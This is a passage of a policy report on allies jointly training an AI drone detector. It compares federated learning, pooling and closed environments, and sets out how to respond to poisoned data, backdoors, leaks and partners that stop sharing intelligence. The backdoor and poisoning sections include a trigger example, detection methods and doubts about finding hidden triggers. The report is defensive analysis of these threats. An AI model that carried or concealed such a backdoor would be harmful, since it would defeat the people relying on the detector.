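FEDAIR is the project most similar to the allies' drone detector. The Swedish company Scaleout ran it under DIANA, NATO's programme for new defence technology, to study federated learning across drones and sensors. Oracle, which supplied the hardware, says local command centres combined the updates even when they had no link to central command. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) says the company tested its platform in live exercises with real drone video, and describes the platform as "not a prototype". Both companies are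 selling the system, and neither account gives detection rates or a comparison with training on pooled data.

Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that Scaleout has since partnered with the French company AI Verse, which generates labeled artificial images. The partners plan to train a first model on artificial images and then improve it in the field with federated learning. If the images are realistic enough, A and B could use artificial images of drones over snow to reduce their dependence on C.

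Other defence projects are at an earlier stage. DAIS's *One Shot Federation for Coalition Model Sharing* describes a method from a British-American research programme. Each partner sends a statistical description of its data, and a server uses the descriptions to generate artificial examples. DAIS reports that the resulting model performs as well as one trained centrally. However, a good description of A's infrared images might reveal what the camera can see. International Security Expo's *Secure Fire Coordination for Allied Coalitions* presents a demonstration in which allies analyse sonar and shipping data using confidential computing, but gives no results.

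None of these accounts reports that a coalition has used a model trained this way in military operations. The American laboratories have made the most progress, having carried out real training on classified computers.

### Pooling, a closed environment or distributed training

The allies' choice depends mainly on who may see the images, who may hold the weights and how many countries take part.

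| | Pooling | Closed environment | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the images go | To a shared host, where members can view them | To a host or the owner's platform, where only approved code reads them | Nowhere |
| Who can check them | Every member | The owner and agreed inspectors | The owner, and inspectors who visit |
| Who holds the weights during training | The host | The host | Every participant, in every round |
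| Best for | A few countries that trust each other with the images | Very sensitive images, or members with uneven security | Five or more countries whose images cannot leave home |

Federated learning would cut the allies' average yearly loss to theft from about 53,000 images, with one pooled copy, to 34,000.

But it does not fit their draft terms. C would receive the common detector's weights in every round, before A could test whether they reveal A's images. For the secret detector, either C would have to hold weights that the terms forbid it to have, or A and B would have to train without C's pictures of drones over snow. Protected processors in C might keep the weights hidden, but C's staff would have physical access to the processors.

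The mix in the draft terms is the better choice, with B's and C's images pooled on the host in A, and A's images closed to C. Protected processors would give B and C some assurance that A's staff are not copying their images or changing the training program, as long as the allies don't use them to replace inspections.

If A refused to let B and C inspect the host, the three countries could still train the common detector by federated learning. A would first have to accept that C receives the weights before testing. The allies should then clip every update, check it against trusted images and run some rounds without C to see what changes. The case for federated learning would be stronger if four more countries joined, because Krum's original guarantee would cover two malicious participants out of seven. Countries with unusual images would still risk having their honest updates discarded.

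## Responding to a leak, a poisoned dataset or a broken partnership

Whichever way the allies train the detector, something can still go wrong once it is in use. Suppose B's radar confirms 40 drones of one type in a week, and the common detector raises the alarm for only 12 of them. It used to catch nine in ten. The allies would respond in this order:

1. **Notice the fault.** Guard posts report every drone that radar or soldiers confirmed and the detector missed. Without such independent sightings, a missed drone leaves no record.
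2. **Look for the cause.** Engineers first check that the weights at each post match the signed hash of the approved version, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing periodically. If they match, the engineers look for drift or poisoned data.
3. **Freeze the suspect data.** Key servers stop releasing keys for the images, and the host stops any training job that uses them. Nobody deletes anything, because investigators need the evidence. B stops overwriting its backup, which may hold the last clean copy.
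4. **Trace the models.** If the suspect batch arrived six weeks ago and the allies retrain both detectors weekly, 12 versions have learned from it. So has any model that B built on one of them or trained on their answers. The provenance log and training records should produce this list quickly.
5. **Warn the allies.** The first warning goes out within 24 hours, even if the cause is unknown, over a channel that does not run through the host. It tells soldiers what to do, such as checking every low-flying "bird" by eye.
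6. **Repair the detector.** The allies retrain it or remove the bad data's influence in some other way.
7. **Restore access.** C's new images go into quarantine until two deliveries in a row pass every check. C keeps receiving warnings throughout.

During the repair, guard posts can go back to the last version trained before the suspect batch arrived. If there isn't one, they should probably keep the faulty detector running. If the affected type makes up 5% of drones, a detector that catches 30% of that type and 90% of the rest still catches 87% overall.

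### Drift or attack

The NSA and its partner agencies offer the rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack, reasoning that attackers often want large effects quickly. But one of their own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would cause an abrupt change.

An abrupt fault is more likely to be an attack than a gradual one, but abruptness doesn't prove an attack. Suppose that 90 of 100 faults are natural and 10 are attacks, and that 30% of the natural faults and 70% of the attacks appear abruptly. There would then be 27 abrupt natural faults and seven abrupt attacks, so an abrupt fault would have about a 21% chance of being an attack, compared with about 5% for a gradual fault. The allies should investigate abrupt faults first, even though most of them would be natural.

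The allies can learn more from a fixed set of test images. The model's weights do not change between updates, so the same images should always get the same scores.

| Score on the fixed images | Performance on live images | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Worse | Drift, a new enemy tactic, or poison that the test images do not cover |
| Worse after an update | Worse | The new training data or a fault in the training program |
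| Worse without an update | Worse | Altered weights or a faulty device |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No fault, or a backdoor whose trigger has not appeared |

A backdoor may cause no noticeable change in a detector's average performance, gradual or abrupt, even after the enemy starts to use it. Suppose 1,000 drones cross in a week and the detector normally catches 90% of them. If 20 of the drones carry the trigger and the detector misses all 20, its detection rate falls to 88.2%, a drop that could easily be chance.

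Analysts therefore need to find what the missed drones have in common. If they all have an orange stripe, A can paint the stripe on one of its own drones and film it. The allies then run the film through the current detector and through a trial detector trained without the suspect images. If only the current detector misses the drone, the images are probably poisoned. If both miss it, the stripe is probably good camouflage.

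Banerjee and Aarne doubt that testing a model's behaviour will reveal a backdoor when the testers don't know its trigger. They have more confidence in examining the model's internal workings, although an attacker could design a backdoor to evade that too.

### Retraining, unlearning and separate models

Once the allies know which batch is bad, they should remove all of it. If analysts have found 200 false labels in a batch of 5,000 images, they may have missed another 50, and removing the whole batch shrinks the pool by only 0.5%.

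**Full retraining** is the cleanest repair. If all of C's images must be removed, the host's eight processors can train a new detector on the other 900,000 in just over six hours. The new detector will have learned nothing from C's images, provided the old detector produced none of the remaining labels. Testing the new detector and installing it at 1,000 guard posts will take longer than training it.

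Retraining a very large model may be unaffordable. Banerjee and Aarne warn that if a poisoned behaviour is hard to unlearn, a leading AI company might have to restart its training run, which they expect would be "financially catastrophic".

**Machine unlearning** adjusts the existing weights instead, for example through brief training that raises the loss on the unwanted images and keeps it low on the rest. *High-Dimensional Statistics* and *Position* raise doubts about such methods, so the allies have little reason to rely on them. After engineers try to remove a backdoor this way, a detector could stop responding to the orange stripe they tested but still respond to a red one. The most reliable check is to compare the result with a detector retrained without the images, but once the allies have that detector, they no longer need unlearning.

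A third approach, which the allies must set up before training, is to divide the million images into ten equal groups, called shards, train a separate model on each and average the models' scores. If C's images fill one shard, the other nine models were not trained on them. The allies can delete the tenth model at once and, if they have 100,000 replacement images, train a new one in about 42 minutes.

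This works only if the allies sort the images by contributor. If they spread C's images evenly, all ten models will have been trained on them and will need retraining. But sorting makes the combined detector worse at whatever only C's images show. For a drone over snow, C's model might give a score of 0.95 and the other nine 0.40 each. The average is 0.455, below the threshold of 0.5, so the detector raises no alarm. If C's model counts for half the result whenever there is snow, the score rises to 0.675, but a backdoor in C's images would then also have much more influence on the detector's results in snow.

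Separate models limit the damage from poisoned data that affects ordinary drones. The NSA notes that bad data may reach only some of the models, leaving most of them accurate. If C's model scores a marked drone 0.05 and the others score it 0.95, the average is 0.86 and the alarm still sounds.

| Repair | Time on the host to remove C's images | Remaining influence of C's images | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
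| Full retraining | About six hours | None | Very expensive for large models |
| Machine unlearning | Probably much less | Hard to know | No reliable check short of retraining |
| Ten separate models | None, or 42 minutes with replacement images | None in the other nine | Worse on rare images, and ten times the computing at each guard post |

Full retraining is the best choice for a detector this small. Separate models would make more sense if each training run took weeks, or if the allies expected members to leave often.

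### After a leak

Retraining does nothing about stolen files. The allies cannot recall copies of images or weights, so they have to change whatever the copies reveal.

| Stolen item | What the enemy keeps | What the allies can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | Anything it has already copied and opened | Issue new ones within hours |
| Infrared images | The camera's range and blind spots | Camera positions and settings |
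| Model weights | A copy on which to test paint and flight paths | The detector, by retraining with new images of its weak spots |
| Recorded tracks | Gaps in radar coverage and habits of the defenders | Radar sites, patrol routes and schedules |

Changing tactics can remove much of a leak's value to the enemy. Suppose the stolen images show that A's cameras can see nine kilometres, and A has placed them 20 kilometres apart along a straight border. The enemy now knows there is a two-kilometre gap in coverage between each pair. Moving the cameras to 15 kilometres apart closes the gaps, but a 300-kilometre border then needs about 20 cameras instead of 15.

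Retraining the detector is a weaker remedy because the new version may share many of the old one's blind spots if it learned from mostly the same images. The allies should therefore assume that some of what the enemy learned from testing the stolen copy will still be useful.

### When a partner stops sharing

The best-documented break in wartime sharing began on 5 March 2025, when the United States restricted the intelligence it gave Ukraine shortly after pausing military aid, according to Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) also suspended Ukraine's accounts on a portal that gives more than 55 partner countries unclassified satellite images. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) reports that Ukraine could still buy images directly from satellite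 companies.

*What Trump's intelligence sharing pause cost Ukraine* (2025), an opinion piece in The Counteroffensive, describes the effects of losing American radar data, satellite images and warnings of missile launches. Crews of HIMARS, an American precision rocket launcher, had to find targets with their own drones. Ukraine also had its radio intercepts, three satellites and some French help. Russian forces took more territory during the pause, though it is unclear how much the missing intelligence contributed. Nobody interviewed for the piece considered the pause an irreversible catastrophe.

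The United States lifted the suspension on 11 March, after talks at which Ukraine signalled it was open to a 30-day ceasefire, as Lee (2025) reports in *US resumes military aid and intelligence sharing*. Users of the satellite portal had access again by the next day, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*.

A second interruption came in October 2026. According to h.ua's *Зеленський заявив, що США відновили обмін розвідданими з Україною* (2026), President Zelensky's office said the interruption lasted three days, and Zelensky said Ukraine gets data on Russian ballistic missile launches only from the United States. Murdoch (2026), in *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine*, reports that several attacks on Kyiv within a week came without advance alerts, leaving no time to warn civilians. Separately, SpaceX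 restricted Ukraine's Starshield terminals, the military version of Starlink, without notice.

The US and Ukrainian governments disagreed about whether intelligence sharing had stopped. President Trump said that week that it was continuing, according to Reuters' *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says* (2026). NV's *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US had threatened to cut off all intelligence over the refinery strikes.

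An ally therefore needs its own way to detect that a partner is withholding data. If C sends a regular "link working" signal, B can tell when the connection breaks, but not when C chooses to leave out certain tracks. B can check for such omissions by comparing C's reports with what B's own sensors detect later. If C normally reports 80% of the drones that cross into B, and misses are independent, the chance that five in a row would arrive unreported is only 0.03% (0.2<sup>5</sup>).

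Allies have also limited what they give the United States. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they now decided case by case what to share with it, citing concerns about politicised intelligence and human rights. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) reports that neither head could rule out that raw data about Dutch citizens was still reaching the United States. Himes and Castro (2025), two members of Congress, wrote to the US director of national intelligence that the Dutch limits extended to intelligence on Russia.

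Bertrand (2025) reports in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* that Britain stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered American strikes on them illegal and did not want to be complicit. The suspension had lasted more than a month when Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (2025) discussed it. The British government would not comment on intelligence matters and called the United States its closest ally, according to Washington Examiner's *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes* (2025). Canada took the milder step of telling Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats, while planning to keep working with the US Coast Guard (Just Security, *Early Edition*, 2025).

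No end date for the Dutch or British limits is public. The Dutch services began exchanging more, including raw data, with a group of northern European partners. By September 2026, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was looking for partners to reduce the country's dependence on American data, according to Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026). Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a wider trend towards autonomy among American allies.

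### Keeping the detector working when an ally leaves

The draft terms for A, B and C require 90 days' notice, but Ukraine's experience suggests that a partner may give none. Each ally therefore needs its own images, the current common detector, a signed copy of the training program and at least one processor on its own territory.

| Who leaves | What the others lose that day | What still works | What they should prepare |
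|---|---|---|---|
| A | The host and 600,000 images | Detectors at the guard posts, and the backup in B | Two processors in B, which could retrain on 400,000 images in about 11 hours |
| B | The backup and 300,000 images | The host in A | A second encrypted backup in C |
| C | 100,000 images and C's radar tracks | The host and the backup | Their own footage of drones over snow, and radar that covers the border with C |

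The ally that leaves also needs a fallback. The draft terms let the remaining allies use existing detectors for 12 more months but give the departing ally no such right. Giving it the same 12 months would fix this. During that time, C could train a detector on its own 100,000 images in under six hours on one processor, although it would probably be much worse than the shared one.

The backup creates a problem if A leaves, because B and C can together open A's 540,000 ordinary images even though they are no longer allowed to train on them. Requiring A's key would prevent this, but the images would then be unreadable if a missile destroyed A's data centre and keys. A trusted fourth country could hold a spare key and release it only if A asked or A's data centre was destroyed.

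Destroying encryption keys can also help protect shared data when a partnership ends. The NSA's methods for clearing a drive include cryptographic erasure, which usually means deleting the key to encrypted data. If A deletes the only keys to an image, nobody can open the remaining encrypted copies, wherever they are. Deleting the keys does not affect images that someone has already opened or models trained on them.

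Most disputes will not end the partnership, so the terms should also allow a partial suspension. If A objects to a weapon that B has built on the detector, A could stop supplying updates for that weapon and keep everything else running. The allies could also agree never to suspend warnings of an incoming attack. No court is likely to enforce that promise in time, but the promise would make it a clear breach to cut off warnings silently.

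Once a year, the allies should disconnect one member for a day without telling the guard posts which member it will be. If 970 of 1,000 posts keep working, the allies know to fix the other 30 before a partnership actually breaks down.

### Reporting attacks on AI data

Three countries on their own will see few attacks, so they will learn slowly. If each country detects one serious poisoning attempt every four years, A, B and C will together detect one every 16 months, while 32 countries would detect one about every six weeks.

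Banerjee and Aarne propose an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the US Department of Homeland Security for sharing such experience. Its members would be leading AI developers, data centre operators and American security agencies. Companies would report incidents and new methods of attack, and the agencies would share what they know about the attackers and warn of operations under way. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for a centre with the same name, but Banerjee and Aarne object that that one would cover critical infrastructure sectors that use AI and leave out the companies that develop it.

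Competition law is one obstacle to companies sharing reports of data poisoning. American law protects companies that share ordinary cyber security warnings, but that protection may not cover these reports. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want an explicit exemption. The AI companies already have an information-sharing agreement through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but the group has no government members and lacks these legal protections. A broad exemption could let competitors exchange commercial plans by presenting them as security information, so the exemption should cover only technical details of attacks.

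A more serious objection is that the centre's files would list weaknesses nobody has fixed yet. An intruder who copied them would know which attacks work, and a member who leaked the description of a new screening test would help attackers practise against it. Companies may also choose not to report incidents if they expect a regulator or customer to use the reports against them. Banerjee and Aarne, who propose test attacks on AI companies, suggest classifying the full results and circulating only anonymous lessons. The centre could do the same with incident reports, although an anonymous lesson may omit the detail another victim needs to recognise the same attack.

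The proposed membership includes no allied governments, so A, B and C would learn of an attack on an American developer only if an American agency chose to tell them. They could start by setting up their own small reporting desk that accepts anonymous reports and gives every member the hashes of known bad images. Members could check a million images against this list in minutes without revealing any of them, though an attacker could evade the check by changing a single pixel in an image.
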